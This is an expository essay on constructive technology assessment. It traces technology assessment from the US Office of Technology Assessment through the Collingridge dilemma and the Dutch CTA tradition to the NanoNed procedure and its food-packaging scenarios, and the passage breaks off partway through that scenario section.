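# Constructive technology assessment: its aims, its time demands, and whether it produces wider solutions

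## Technology assessment and the origin of the constructive approach

Technology assessment (TA) is the systematic study of a technology's likely effects on society, done to inform decisions about the technology. Constructive technology assessment (CTA) is a branch of TA that researchers and officials in the Netherlands developed from the mid-1980s. Its practitioners report on effects but also try to influence how engineers and firms design and introduce a technology, mainly by involving users, citizens and other outsiders while the design can still change. Critics complain that this takes too much time and that the results rarely reach beyond the project. The history of TA, which began in the United States as written expert advice to a legislature, makes both complaints easier to judge.

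### Expert advice for Congress

Technology assessment (TA) grew out of technology forecasting. In the 1950s analysts began to forecast technical trends so that large corporations and government agencies could adjust their investments, and large think tanks such as RAND and later Hudson came to produce many of these forecasts (van den Ende, Mulder and colleagues, 1998, *Traditional and modern Technology Assessment*). Public concern about the harmful effects of technology grew in the same period, and some of those effects appeared only long after a technology had come into use. Analysts in the United States responded by studying how a technology would affect society. Joseph Coates defined these assessments as policy studies of the effects of introducing, extending or modifying a technology, emphasizing consequences that are "unintended, indirect or delayed". Practitioners disagreed about whether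 to stick to fact-finding or also judge a technology's contribution to the public good.

According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Document of the Day* (2009), a committee of the US House of Representatives began serious work on technology assessment in 1965, and one of its subcommittees published the first report to use the term in October 1966. Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) through *The Technology Assessment Act of 1972*. In the Act, Congress explained that applications of technology were growing in scale and reach, and that neither the federal agencies nor its own mechanisms could supply independent and timely information about them.

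The Office's basic function was to provide "early indications of the probable beneficial and adverse impacts" of technology. Its staff had to identify impacts, trace cause and effect where they could, compare alternative technologies and programmes, and present the findings to the relevant committees. Six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties, sat on its board along with a non-voting director. A committee chairman, the board or the director could request an assessment. Congress also barred the Office from running its own laboratories, pilot plants or test facilities, so its analysts studied technologies but took no part in making them.

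The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) produced 750 reports and technical assessments in 23 years, by the Wilson Center's count, on subjects from fertility treatment to climate change. To stay neutral, its analysts often set out several policy options based on different values, so that one might favour government intervention and another the market. OTA closed on 29 September 1995. Van den Ende and colleagues attribute the closure to budget politics, saying that the Republicans who had won Congress in 1994 wanted to show that they would cut Congress's own services first.

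Early technology assessment (TA) assumed that analysts could predict both the course of a technology and its social effects. The oil crises of the 1970s, which few people had expected, weakened this premise by making many assessments worthless, including some that hardly anyone had thought of as being about energy. Forecasts of the technology itself were also unreliable. In 1970, one forecaster predicted that glass fibre would replace synthetic fibres as the reinforcing material in tyres, but it never caught on. Some analysts began to make more modest claims. Two Dutch researchers, Ruud Smits and Jos Leyten, redefined TA as analysis together with debate about the analysis, meant to help the people involved work out their own strategies. Practitioners of this newer style no longer claimed to be objective.

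*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, judges the record of formal TA more harshly. It concludes that formal TA rarely informed collective decisions about risk in advance, and that its practitioners tended to move to easier questions or let the exercise become mere procedure.

### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, doubted that forecasts of a technology's effects would ever be good enough. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), he described what later writers call the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is young, people can change it fairly easily, but they do not know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

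A technology becomes harder to change as firms invest in it, users acquire skills and habits around it, legislators write rules that presuppose it, and engineers build other technologies that depend on it. Collingridge called this entrenchment.

For example, Schippl (2024), in *Technology assessment and the governance of automated vehicles*, describes two courses that self-driving cars could take. As private vehicles, they might draw passengers away from public transport, whose operators would then cut services and lose more passengers. As shared shuttles, they might extend public transport, especially in rural areas, since there would be no driver to pay. A government that preferred the shuttles could steer towards them easily before habits and business models had settled, but it could not yet be sure which course the cars would take. It would know once bus services had shrunk, but steering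 would then be much harder.

Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, find that the dilemma rests on assumptions about time, knowledge and who has the power to act. The assumption about knowledge is weaker than it looks because, as *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out, new technologies often cause harm in familiar ways. Even a new kind of engine produces air pollutants that chemists already understand if it burns fuel, so regulators need not wait for decades of experience before they know what to control. Most of the big successes in environmental and safety regulation over the past forty years dealt with familiar harms like these, even though regulators usually let millions of dirty cars onto the road before they began cleaning them up. The dilemma therefore describes a common tendency, which is strongest where the harm depends on how people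 will respond to a technology. Schippl argues that in his own example, German policy on self-driving cars, the problem is less ignorance of the cars' consequences than the lack of a shared idea of what the transport system should become.

Leaded petrol shows that early knowledge may not be enough either. Many experts warned of the health risks at a hearing in the United States in 1925, when industry could have used an equally effective alcohol additive that experts judged to be cleaner. Industry chose lead anyway, and the rest of the world followed. For several decades almost nobody outside industry studied the effects, and Europe phased out leaded petrol only between 1998 and 2005, according to the European Environment Agency. This history fits the second half of the dilemma well but not the first, because experts gave their warning in time and the people choosing the additive gave it too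 little weight.

On the assumption about power, Liebert and Schmidt observe that Collingridge saw technology as something politicians and regulators control from outside. His remedies mostly fit that view. He advised decision-makers to keep several technical options open, avoid depending heavily on any one, proceed in small, reversible steps, and watch constantly for errors, all of which make a technology easier to correct later. The Dutch researchers who developed CTA concentrated instead on the distance between the people who design a technology and the people who have to deal with its effects.

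### Promotion on one side, control on the other

Johan Schot, a historian of technology who helped develop CTA, argues in an encyclopedia entry, *Constructive Technology Assessment*, that modern societies handle technology on two separate tracks. On the first, designers in laboratories are free to tinker without thinking about social effects, on the theory that doing so would hamper their creativity. They then release the finished product into the world to bring welfare and progress. On the second, regulators respond to whatever harm appears by limiting how people may apply a technology, but they leave its development alone. Government is divided in the same way, with some ministries funding innovation and others regulating the results.

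TA ended up on the second track. It was usually written for legislators and officials, and it usually assessed options that engineers had already designed. Schot (2001) points out in *Towards New Forms of Participatory Technology Development* that this was true even of the later versions in which citizens took part, because they too served public policy and left the technology as it was. On this account, assessment comes late because it is on the second track, and faster or better analysts would not change that.

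Van den Ende and colleagues describe a Dutch study of car recycling from around 1990 that illustrates the split. Car designers wanted new materials that would reduce weight, as well as more safety, better styling and less corrosion. Firms that dismantled old cars wanted to recover parts and materials and leave less waste, but the new materials made recycling harder. Each group was solving its own problem sensibly, but the two belonged to separate networks. Talks between them and changes to the design process contributed to a solution.

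Schot's broader evidence that the two-track system failed is environmental. Governments greatly expanded regulation from the 1980s, yet chimney filters and catalytic converters did not solve the underlying problems, which in his view called for drastic cuts in the use of energy and resources. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, by contrast, credits industrial democracies with remarkable success in reducing known pollution and limiting the risks of new technologies. The two judgements are partly compatible, since a country can clean up its exhaust gases while burning more fuel. But the contrast narrows the Dutch case for intervening in design. Regulation after the fact can work tolerably well where a filter or an emission limit is enough, so the case is strongest where a society would need a different kind of product.

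### How technology and society shape each other

Intervening in design only makes sense if design is open to social influence. During the 1980s, historians and sociologists of technology assembled many cases against the older view that technology followed its own technical logic and society adapted to the results. The founders of CTA built on this work and on evolutionary economics, in which new technologies vary and markets and institutions select among them.

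Schot uses the telephone as one example. Early telephone companies sold it as a practical tool for business and the household, and discouraged customers from chatting, which they considered frivolous. Customers chatted anyway, and the companies took some time to recognize the market for it. As the telephone changed how people kept in touch, they also changed what it was used for. Early twentieth-century car makers likewise found no existing demand for cars, and learned only gradually which features mattered to buyers.

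Design also influences a technology's social effects. Designers have to make assumptions about who will use a product, what infrastructure will exist and who will be responsible when it fails. Sociologists of technology call such a set of assumptions a script. If products carry scripts, some of their social effects are already outlined in the design before anyone buys one, and people outside the laboratory can examine and dispute them at that stage. CTA tries to use this opportunity by broadening design to include more social aspects and more kinds of participants.

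Constructive technology assessment still faces the Collingridge dilemma. The telephone companies could have consulted any number of people in advance without learning how customers would use a telephone at home, and Schot accepts that technological development is unpredictable. The theory of mutual shaping supports a more modest proposal, which is that participants should anticipate effects repeatedly, during design and again during introduction, and keep the technology flexible enough to act on what they find. This takes much more of everyone's time than a single expert report.

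### From policy memorandum to Rathenau Institute

These ideas reached Dutch policy in 1984, when the government issued a memorandum calling for a form of TA unlike the usual expert analysis, which often relied on complex models. The new TA was meant to make people aware of how technologies might meet the needs of users and society, help them express those needs, and inform decisions continuously. Schot, who wrote the fullest account of these years but was also an insider, notes that research on CTA had influenced the drafting, although the researchers did not publish it until 1987.

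The memorandum led to the founding of the Netherlands Organisation for Technology Assessment (NOTA) in 1986. Its founding decree described TA as studying the consequences of a technology for groups in society "as early as possible", with the purpose of embedding the technology in that society. NOTA's staff came to use a shorter definition of TA as the systematic identification, analysis and evaluation of consequences, "directed at decision-making". This definition omitted the purpose of embedding and did not specify whose decisions NOTA should serve. Some people thought that ministries or Parliament had first claim on its resources. Others wanted it to organise public debates, and still others wanted it to influence the development of technology directly, through CTA.

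For some years NOTA tried all of these. In 1987 it published the study that set out the constructive approach, *Constructief Technologisch Aspectenonderzoek*, by Cornelis Daey Ouwens, Pieter van Hoogstraten, Jaap Jelsma and Arie Rip. They recommended that every technology subsidy programme spend at least 1% of its funds on building TA studies into its decisions from the start. The sum is small, but the proposal would have put assessment inside the budgets that promote technology, whereas OTA stood outside them. NOTA also commissioned research, supported academic work on the concept and held workshops. In another study it concluded that it was feasible for developers to talk with other interested parties during design. This finding encouraged NOTA to start PRISMA, a project on cleaner technology in firms.

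This period of trying everything ended in 1992, when evaluators concluded that NOTA should focus more on Parliament and public debate. The organisation, renamed the Rathenau Institute, took Parliament as its primary client and turned to reports, policy options and public participation. In 1993 it held a three-day debate on transgenic animals, modelled on Danish consensus conferences, in which a panel of 15 lay people questioned experts of their own choosing and wrote a closing statement. Staff still did occasional work on CTA, some of it important in Schot's view, but it was no longer a main activity. The institute that had done most to launch CTA now had a role much closer to OTA's, advising a legislature, but it involved the public far more.

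University researchers had taken up the approach by then. An international workshop on CTA met at the University of Twente in September 1991, and its papers became the book *Managing technology in society* (Rip, Misa and Schot, 1995). But the Netherlands no longer had a national institute that treated CTA as a central task. Schot observes that CTA's further development usually depended on finding a company, government agency or consumer organisation with its own interest in developing it.

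## What constructive technology assessment aims to do

Companies, campaign groups and government agencies have all taken up CTA, often without using the name and with different aims. Its theorists have also stated its purpose in several ways, but most of their statements fit into one sequence. The people who run an assessment first try to broaden design. They expect this to make everyone involved more reflexive, meaning better able to treat technical design and its social effects as one matter and to act accordingly. They expect reflexive designers, users and regulators to then produce "better technology in a better society", which *The past and future of constructive technology assessment* (Schot and Rip, 1997) gives as the overall aim of the approach.

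### From broadening to a better society

In practice, broadening design means bringing together people who would otherwise meet late or never. Schot sorts them by what they do. Technology actors invest in a development programme and keep it going. Societal actors, such as users, workers and citizens, are affected by the results. Regulating actors make rules and represent some kind of general interest. Often another person or body, which Schot calls a meta-actor, has to bring these groups together and manage the exchange. A government agency can fill any of these roles.

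Reflexivity is harder to observe, partly because writers use the word in two senses. Schot means an ability of the people in a design process. Others mean a property of institutions: a sector becomes more reflexive when its firms, funders and regulators routinely consider how technology and society are changing each other. Douglas Robinson's 2024 handbook chapter, *Constructive Technology Assessment*, focuses on the institutional sense. Robinson describes CTA as building "reflexive capacity", which helps organisations work out their strategies while a new technology emerges, spreads and settles into society. An organiser can check for this fairly soon, for instance by asking a firm whether it changed its plans after a workshop. A better society would take decades to appear, and practitioners concede that nobody could attribute it to their workshops.

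The overall aim also leaves open what "better" means. Schot and Rip, whom Stefan Kuhlmann quotes in a chapter also called *Constructive Technology Assessment*, wrote that technology assessment exists to reduce "the human costs of trial and error learning" with new technologies. On that reading, a better technology at least harms fewer people while a society learns how to use it. But *Making the invisible visible*, an article on the values in technology assessment, raises a question about their phrase: what is better, for whom, and why? Schot gives no general answer, because in his account the participants decide what is desirable during the process.

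In his 2001 article, Schot treats broadening as an end in itself and accepts that its results are uncertain. He also assumes that it will eventually lead to better outcomes, meaning ones that more people can accept and that have fewer adverse effects. These views are compatible, but they can lead to different judgments of the same project. Suppose that a manufacturer, its customers and an environmental group spend a year redesigning a product, and the version sold in shops is much like the old one. The project succeeded if broadening is the end, but if broadening is a means, the year was wasted unless it led to better outcomes later. The complaint that CTA's results rarely spread beyond the project has most force if broadening is a means.

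Schot has two reasons for expecting better outcomes. First, designers who deal with users and critics from the start have to explain what they are doing, and can accommodate more of what those people want. Second, in a society where this had become normal, many more people would be able to criticise a technology in detail and contribute to its design. Engineers could then treat resistance as a sign that the design needed more work rather than as fear of technology. Both reasons are plausible, but they are predictions rather than findings. A design cannot satisfy everyone when their wishes conflict, and the second reason assumes a society that a single project cannot create.

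Schot later changed his position. In his encyclopedia entry, *Constructive Technology Assessment*, he writes that broadening is not an end in itself and that "broader" does not necessarily mean "better". A broader process is better only where it leaves room for anticipation, reflexivity and learning. In 2001 he had already proposed these as criteria for judging a CTA process, but in the entry the whole case for broadening depends on them.

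### Anticipation, reflexivity and social learning

Anticipation means that participants raise likely social effects while designers can still act on them. Schot thinks designers rarely do this by themselves because they have enough trouble foreseeing the market, so they deal with effects one at a time as problems appear. He cites Jaap Jelsma and Arie Rip's advice that firms study social effects on a separate track alongside product development. Designers can also postpone choices. In one of Schot's examples, the design of a disposal site allowed for later changes to reduce risk, which gave designers and social groups time to negotiate what a safe site would be.

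A project can anticipate many of a technology's effects and still lack reflexivity. Engineers might list a product's likely effects on privacy, pass the list to the legal department and leave the product unchanged. In a reflexive process, they would recognise that every technical option has its own social effects, and would consider the technical and social sides together when choosing between options. Schot expects this to start arguments, because people discover early what others have been assuming about them. He seems less worried by the arguments than by how they are usually ended. He reports that Jelsma and Brian Wynne, who studied such controversies, found frequent attempts to suppress reflexivity. The people managing a dispute often separate the technical facts from assumptions about the society in which the technology will operate, and severely restrict discussion of solutions that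 would do without the technology. The dispute then dies down, and engineers and regulators return to their usual roles.

Social learning, the remaining criterion, comes in two orders. In first-order learning, participants work out what users already want and what regulators already require, and connect this to features of the design. In second-order learning, they question those wants and requirements. For example, a car maker that learns that drivers dislike engine noise and builds a quieter engine has done first-order learning. If the maker and the drivers start to ask whether people need their own cars for most journeys, that is second-order learning. Schot associates second-order learning with more radical change, and he expects a good CTA process to include both.

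Some evidence suggests that broadening encourages people to question their assumptions. In *Strategic niche management and sustainable innovation journeys*, Schot and Geels review ten years of research on experiments with new technologies in fields such as transport, energy, agriculture and sanitation, mainly in western Europe. Projects whose networks were broad and included outsiders produced more second-order learning. But many projects had narrow networks and stayed with first-order learning. Their organisers treated users as consumers with given needs, and used standard surveys and usability trials to find out whether the technology met those needs. Projects that failed often had too few outsiders and too little second-order learning. Other failed projects had too little involvement from established organisations, which left them short of resources and institutional support.

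The evidence is limited because the researchers looked back at projects that nobody had run according to their recommendations. They found a pattern but did not test the method. Some of them also stress that outsiders join, and participants rethink their assumptions, only under some particular pressure, such as a sense of urgency.

### Three strategies

Schot and Rip name three general strategies for CTA: technology forcing, strategic niche management, and loci for alignment. These strategies require very different amounts of contact between the people involved.

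In technology forcing, a government writes a social goal into regulation, such as a limit on the pollutants in car exhaust, and leaves developers to find a way of meeting it. Schot counts this as CTA because a well-designed rule can lead developers, users and regulators to respond to one another while a technology takes shape, even if they never meet. He includes it even though the founders of CTA had complained about regulators who leave design alone. A rule can easily fall short of that aim. Car makers could meet the exhaust limits by fitting catalytic converters, which Schot regards as an inadequate remedy, without anyone discussing how people travel.

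Strategic niche management gives a new technology a protected space, such as a subsidised trial, where people can use it before it has to compete. New technologies usually work poorly at first, and many with environmental promise never make it from the laboratory to the market. Van den Ende and colleagues give the example of experiments with electric cars in the United States and the Netherlands. Such a trial can teach its organisers about the vehicle, drivers' preferences, maintenance, regulations and environmental effects.

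According to Schot and Geels, successful niches depend on expectations, networks and learning. Expectations help most when they are widely shared, specific enough to guide the work, and supported by results from the trials. The network should include several kinds of participants, with enough standing in their own organisations to commit money and staff. Participants have to gather facts about the technology (first-order learning) and also rethink their assumptions about it (second-order learning).

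Anique Hommels, Peter Peters and Wiebe Bijker object that this approach protects innovations too much. They think an innovation has a better chance if it faces risks and opposition from the outset. Schot and Geels answer that the approach had always included controlled exposure to such pressures. They add that the more radical innovations would never get going without some protection, because neither customers nor firms are pushing for them. They agree, however, that researchers should pay more attention to how protection ends. They also accept that niches need help from outside developments to transform a whole sector, although the early work had suggested that niches could do this alone.

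Strategic niche management fits awkwardly with Schot's refusal to build particular goals into CTA. Its developers designed it for innovations they already considered socially desirable, above all for sustainability. Users in an electric car trial can influence what kind of car is developed, but somebody has already decided that electric cars deserve support.

Loci for alignment are forums in which developers and other interested parties meet and adjust their plans to one another. Van den Ende and colleagues describe one example, a Dutch project on "sustainable washing". Its organisers brought together producers, consumers and experts on washing, washing machines and textiles to discuss images of how people might do their laundry in future. They refined the images, tested public reaction in a large survey, and thought that collective washing experiments might follow. A panel testing a new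 machine at home would have had little reason to consider doing without one. Schot and Rip report that explicit CTA has concentrated on dialogue and on early interaction with new participants, so most of it has been closer to this strategy than to the others.

### What falls outside the definition

CTA requires more than asking users for their opinions. Car makers hold "clinics", where they invite drivers to try the latest model and fill in a structured questionnaire. Schot points out that if the questions are only about comfort, speed and acceleration, drivers will seem to want only more of these. The makers do not ask drivers to define the problem or encourage them to try other ways of getting around. They hear from people outside the design team and may well learn something useful about seats, but the questionnaire limits them to first-order learning and gives drivers no opportunity to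 raise the wider effects of cars.

The residents of Groningen, in the northern Netherlands, had much more freedom. In 1995 they organised four intensive workshops to design solutions to the city's persistent traffic congestion. They drew up projections of how Groningen could be accessible in the future, and several traffic systems that Schot calls innovative and feasible. But the designers of the traffic system did not attend, so the residents and the engineers could not influence each other. Schot concludes that CTA loses its essential purpose without such interaction.

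This seems a little inconsistent with his view that interaction can be diffuse and need not bring people together in one room. The engineers' absence would have mattered less if they had later had to respond to the residents' plans, but Schot describes no such response. Rijkswaterstaat, the Dutch public works agency, avoided the problem in its Infralab, where it invited drivers, neighbours of a planned project, local police and environmental organisations to discuss road problems and possible solutions. Unlike the Groningen residents, these participants were talking to the organisation that would build the road. Van den Ende and colleagues report that the discussions sometimes led to a different solution from the one expected.

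Many people who favour CTA also favour wind energy, but Schot says that developing wind energy does not automatically count as CTA, any more than developing a security system against bank fraud does. If a firm's engineers design a turbine on their own and then look for somewhere to put it, the project may reduce pollution without broadening the design process. Van den Ende and colleagues, however, list windmills developed by citizens among the interventions found mainly in CTA. Developing the same technology can therefore count as CTA or not, depending on who takes part in the design. A firm could also run an excellent CTA process on a product with no environmental merit. Anyone who wants CTA to deliver sustainability has to bring that goal to the process, and may fail to persuade the other participants.

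### Related forms of assessment

Participatory technology assessment is the approach most similar to CTA, but it usually informs policy without influencing the design, as the 1993 debate on transgenic animals did. But in Schot's encyclopedia entry, dialogue workshops, consensus conferences, scenario workshops and citizen reports all count as CTA when they focus on influencing design and technical change. Van den Ende and colleagues distinguish the two less sharply, and treat participatory assessment, including the Infralab, as one of the intervention methods that practitioners use mainly in CTA.

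David Guston and Daniel Sarewitz proposed real-time technology assessment in the United States in 2002. It is a large research programme in which social scientists and policy researchers work with natural scientists and engineers from the outset. Researchers at Arizona State University took it up for nanotechnology. CTA also starts early, but its advocates have concentrated on strategies and tools for using an assessment to shape a technology as it is developed, which do not require a joint research programme. The Centre for Social Innovation in Vienna, however, gives "real-time technology assessment" as another name for CTA in a short definition headed *Constructive Technology Assessment*, and other writers use the real-time label for a family of approaches that includes CTA.

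Ethical technology assessment starts from moral questions, such as whether a technology respects privacy or treats people fairly. An assessor might judge the technology against an explicit legal or moral norm, which *Making the invisible visible* counts as one form of normative evaluation. CTA has no such norm of its own. Participants may well raise privacy, but if they do not, the three criteria do not require the organisers to raise it. A design that suits all the participants could still wrong someone who did not take part. CTA practitioners, in turn, complain that some ethical work extrapolates from the most dramatic promises, such as human enhancement, and loses touch with the choices that laboratories and firms face now.

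Van den Ende and colleagues distinguish CTA from two further types. In strategic technology assessment, analysts help an organisation or group to form its own policy on a technology. In backcasting, they describe a future they consider necessary and work back to the research it would require. A Dutch government programme, for example, started from a world fifty years ahead that kept within ecological limits, preserved welfare in the North and achieved equity between North and South. Its planners calculated that the eco-efficiency of technology or human activities would have to increase twentyfold.

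Backcasting assumes considerable agreement about where society should go, so van den Ende and colleagues consider it unsuitable for highly polarised disputes. CTA can begin without that agreement. Their definition still gives CTA more direction than Schot's does. They say it should shape technology "in socially desirable directions" and help participants develop a common view of the problem, whereas Schot does not promise that participants will agree.

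### Does it have to be democratic?

CTA invites outsiders into design, and under the Vienna definition it aims to democratise innovation. Schot acknowledges that CTA's founders did not make democratic criteria a prominent goal. His three criteria are meant to reveal whether the design process is changing, whereas democratic criteria deal mainly with who gets included in making public policy. He considers the two sets complementary, and thinks it clear that CTA will make design more democratic for both individuals and groups.

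Whether constructive technology assessment improves democracy depends on what one means by democracy. Schot borrows a distinction from the political scientist Frank Laird. On a pluralist view, citizens pursue their interests through organised groups, and democracy improves as more groups enter the process, participate meaningfully and learn from it. On a direct-participation view, individual lay people have to take part, improve their understanding, have equal access to resources and influence the final decision. A workshop attended by firms, a consumer organisation and an environmental group could do fairly well by the pluralist standard but would do badly by the direct-participation standard, because hardly anyone would be there as an ordinary citizen.

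Genus (2006), in *Rethinking constructive technology assessment as democratic, reflective, discourse*, argues that CTA's founders should have gone further. He reviews work on CTA alongside research on public participation in science and on reflection in what the sociologist Ulrich Beck called the "risk society". He concludes that CTA's advocates should revise or clarify its core elements, for example by basing interaction and criticism of technology on democratic principles. He also proposes treating an assessment as a discourse. This would draw attention to how participants talk and argue, and so to what limits the role of non-experts and the ability of all participants, including experts, to reflect on themselves. In related work, Genus and Coles note that differences in rhetorical skill may affect what non-experts can contribute.

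Arie Rip and Douglas Robinson replied in 2013 that this criticism judges CTA by an aim it need not have. They observed that people often take the wish to include more actors as a call for participation, and then assume the goal must be democratisation. But an organiser who wants better technology and more reflexive institutions invites outsiders because they know and care about things that developers overlook. Rip and Robinson did not claim the sole right to set CTA's goals, but they argued that an activity should suit the goals its organisers have chosen. When their own workshops do so, they held, it is inappropriate to criticise them as insufficiently democratic. They also doubted that engaging the public early is always better, because members of the public may have little power to act on what they say and the exercise can turn out empty, whereas CTA brings in stakeholders who have something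 at risk.

The reply works against a critic who assumes that every assessment should be democratic. A firm need not choose nurses democratically before asking them about the design of a hospital pump. But the reply does not resolve Genus's concern, because the overall aim is a better society and, on Schot's account, the participants decide what "better" means. If the organisers invite mainly people with a recognised stake, those people's view of a good outcome becomes the standard for the project. Developers often welcome and pay for these exercises, which gives outsiders a further reason to ask who chose the participants. Rip and Robinson can reasonably decline to make democratisation the purpose of CTA, but they still need some justification for letting a selected group decide what counts as better for everyone else, and democratic principles might provide one.

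## How an assessment is carried out

The organisers of a constructive technology assessment (CTA) choose the participants fairly late, because they first have to find out who depends on whom in the field. Otherwise they can only guess whose presence would matter. Researchers worked out a detailed procedure for this in NanoNed, a Dutch programme in nanotechnology (the engineering of materials and devices at the scale of billionths of a metre). NanoNed was a consortium of eight research institutes, and it paid for doctoral students and postdocs to study the social and economic side of the work. Their CTA projects began in 2004.

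The task was harder for nanotechnology than for washing machines or electric cars, because there were few products to try out, few users to consult, and much of the talk about its future consisted of promises. The NanoNed researchers therefore had to help participants think about events that had not happened yet. In their procedure, an analyst spends time in the field, works out how the organisations in it depend on one another, and asks where those dependencies will lead if nobody acts differently. The analyst then writes scenarios, invites participants, runs a workshop and interviews people again afterwards.

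### Enactors and comparative selectors

The procedure relies on the observation that "insiders" and "outsiders" judge technologies differently. In *Technology assessment*, Garud and Ahlstrom (1997) compared how the two groups assess medical technologies. Insiders develop or promote a technology and look for evidence that it works. Outsiders, such as regulators and users, want to know how it compares with the alternatives.

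The history of the cochlear implant, an electronic device that gives some deaf people a sense of sound, shows the difference. At a conference in San Francisco in 1973, researchers called for systematic tests of implants against hearing aids, visual aids and devices that turn sound into vibration. The US National Institutes of Health then invited laboratories to propose a way of evaluating patients, and Robert Bilger's group at the University of Pittsburgh won the contract. They studied 13 patients who had implants from two leading developers, but struggled because nobody had collected systematic, comparable data on performance. Bilger described much of the insiders' evidence as anecdotal because it was mainly patients' accounts of their experiences. The developers need not have been careless in relying on such accounts, since a patient's delight at hearing a doorbell is useful to someone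 trying to improve an implant. But a health agency cannot tell from it whether a hearing aid would have worked as well.

Arie Rip later replaced "insider" and "outsider" with terms for what people are doing at the time. An enactor is trying to realise a technology and sees the world in terms of what helps or hinders it. A comparative selector weighs the technology against other options. A firm is an enactor of its own products but a comparative selector when it buys components. Greenpeace usually judges technologies from outside, but its German branch was an enactor when it worked with scientists and a manufacturer to develop an environmentally friendly fridge.

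Enactors tend to treat society as a series of barriers. They deal with the business environment first, then with regulation and only then with the wider public. *Constructing Productive Engagement* (te Kulve and Rip, 2011) describes this view as "concentric". Problems with public acceptance therefore come to light late, when they are hard to solve. Enactors can also mistake a question for an attack. For example, someone may ask out of curiosity what happens to a new packaging material after people throw it away. If the developer responds by praising the material and treats any further doubt as hostility to progress, the questioner may well become hostile.

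An assessment needs both groups for this reason. Enactors meeting alone would not learn how a buyer or regulator sees the alternatives. If only comparative selectors met, they could not change the design, as happened in Groningen when the traffic engineers stayed away. The NanoNed researchers call a meeting of the two groups a bridging event. Regulatory hearings, such as those of the US Food and Drug Administration, already bring them together, but by then a developer has a product to defend. A CTA organiser tries to arrange the meeting earlier and without a ruling at the end.

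### Insertion in the field

The analyst begins by visiting laboratories, conferences, planning meetings and the sessions where firms and researchers draw up roadmaps for a technology. NanoNed's researchers call this insertion. They use it to learn which issues people in the field care about and to gain their acceptance, since busy scientists and managers have little reason to attend a stranger's workshop.

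Douglas Robinson did this over several years in Frontiers, a European network of nanotechnology institutes that worked on instruments for the life sciences. He described going from "foreigner" to "regular". He and his colleagues found it helped to offer something in return, such as an overall picture of developments that individual scientists saw only in part. Presenting this picture showed that the analyst knew the field, and the scientists' reactions helped correct the picture.

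If an analyst becomes too welcome, nanoscientists may start to treat the analyst as a colleague who shares their aims, or as a provider of services such as help with roadmaps. Either role makes criticism harder. Robinson and Rip advised analysts to keep moving in and out of the field and to remain visitors, though knowledgeable ones, but offered no set method for doing this.

Insertion also affects the field before any workshop, because people who explain their plans to an outsider may start to think about them differently. Te Kulve and Rip call the organiser an "engagement agent" and warn against posing as a mere facilitator. In *Engagement Agents in the Making*, a commentary on their article, Conley (2011) writes that these agents must be able to move between levels of research, innovation and policy. Conley compares their role with on-site integration research, in which a social scientist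 works alongside researchers in a laboratory. Someone who stays in the laboratory can follow its daily decisions more closely, but sees less of the funders, retailers and regulators who limit those decisions.

The later steps depend on insertion because participants ignore scenarios that do not reflect what matters in their own work, and an organiser who has read only published documents may not know what that is. Insertion in turn depends on the field's willingness to let the analyst in. Nanoscientists regarded the social scientists with suspicion in 2004 but welcomed them some years later, a change the researchers attribute mainly to outside pressure from worries about risk and calls for responsible development. An analyst might wait a long time to be let into a field under less pressure.

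### Dependencies and the endogenous future

The analyst next uses this knowledge to work out what limits people's choices. Some limits come from other levels of activity. For example, a research group might want to take up an unusual topic but be unable to because the funding agency prefers conservative proposals. Organisations that take no part in developing a technology can also matter. In 2004 the reinsurance company Swiss Re issued a report on the risks of nanoparticles. According to te Kulve and Rip, the report turned a contested issue into a legitimate concern.

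People in a field may also have incompatible expectations of one another. *Intervening in emerging nanotechnologies* (Van Merkerk, 2007) develops a way to find these mismatches through a study of lab-on-a-chip technology, which performs laboratory analyses on very small devices. Van Merkerk collected statements about the future roles of various groups and compared what others expected of a group with what its members expected of themselves. In his illustration, several parties assume that general practitioners will use portable devices for blood tests, but the practitioners do not accept them. A company that had consulted only engineers and investors could base its business plan on this mistaken assumption.

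Haico te Kulve applied the diagnosis to food packaging. Researchers were developing plastics with tiny clay particles that keep gases out, silver nanoparticles that kill microbes, and sensors that detect spoiled food. Industry observers expected nanotechnology to change a quarter of the food packaging market within a decade. But producers and retailers were reluctant to invest because they did not know whether consumers would accept the packaging or how governments would regulate it. Regulators were waiting for firms to introduce products before clarifying the rules, a situation Te Kulve and Rip call a waiting game.

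The structure of the sector made it hard for anyone to move first. Brand owners, retailers, distributors, consumers and waste managers could all want different things from a package, so a supplier had no single customer to satisfy. The industry was highly competitive and secretive, but the new materials required firms to cooperate. Large retailers could decide whether a package reached the market. The food company Kraft had started a research consortium on nanotechnology in 2000 but later reduced its visible involvement, and packaging conferences had turned to sustainability.

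The analyst uses a diagnosis like this to work out the endogenous future, the course that present commitments and dependencies make likely if nobody changes strategy. In food packaging, that course was more waiting. This gave te Kulve a realistic place to begin, with the question of what might persuade somebody to go first. A writer who began with the market forecast might have described supermarkets full of packages that report on their contents, and participants would then have discussed the ethics of a product that nobody was willing to pay for.

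### Three scenarios for food packaging

A sociotechnical scenario starts from the endogenous future, adds an attempt to change it, and follows how the other parties respond. The writer includes setbacks that enactors would not expect, because they already have a story in which the technology succeeds. Te Kulve and Rip outline three scenarios for food packaging. In the first, nobody tries to coordinate the sector. In the second, government acts, and in the third, a group of researchers and firms does.

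In "Little Nano", the research institutes recognise the impasse but do not consider it their job to end it. Policy makers and industrialists want useful results sooner, so the institutes shift to work with more immediate uses and do less on packaging that senses or responds to its contents. This produces a few niche applications, and firms are content, but the larger promises fade and discussing their social effects comes to seem pointless. Researchers and funders at the workshop would have to decide whether long-term work with such uncertain benefits deserves protection, and the other participants could ask whether they would miss it.

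"Regulation Helps" starts with continuing public debate about nanoparticles. Under pressure from policy makers and campaign groups, food agencies begin to assess and regulate the health and environmental risks. The rules make consumers and retailers more confident, and large firms cautiously go ahead. But small firms find the rules expensive to meet, and with only a few products each, they would struggle to survive a controversy, so some leave the field. Regulators have to choose between acting now, when clear rules might favour the largest companies, and waiting until there are more products to learn from. Small firms have to consider whether to stay, and large firms may find that they prefer to be regulated.

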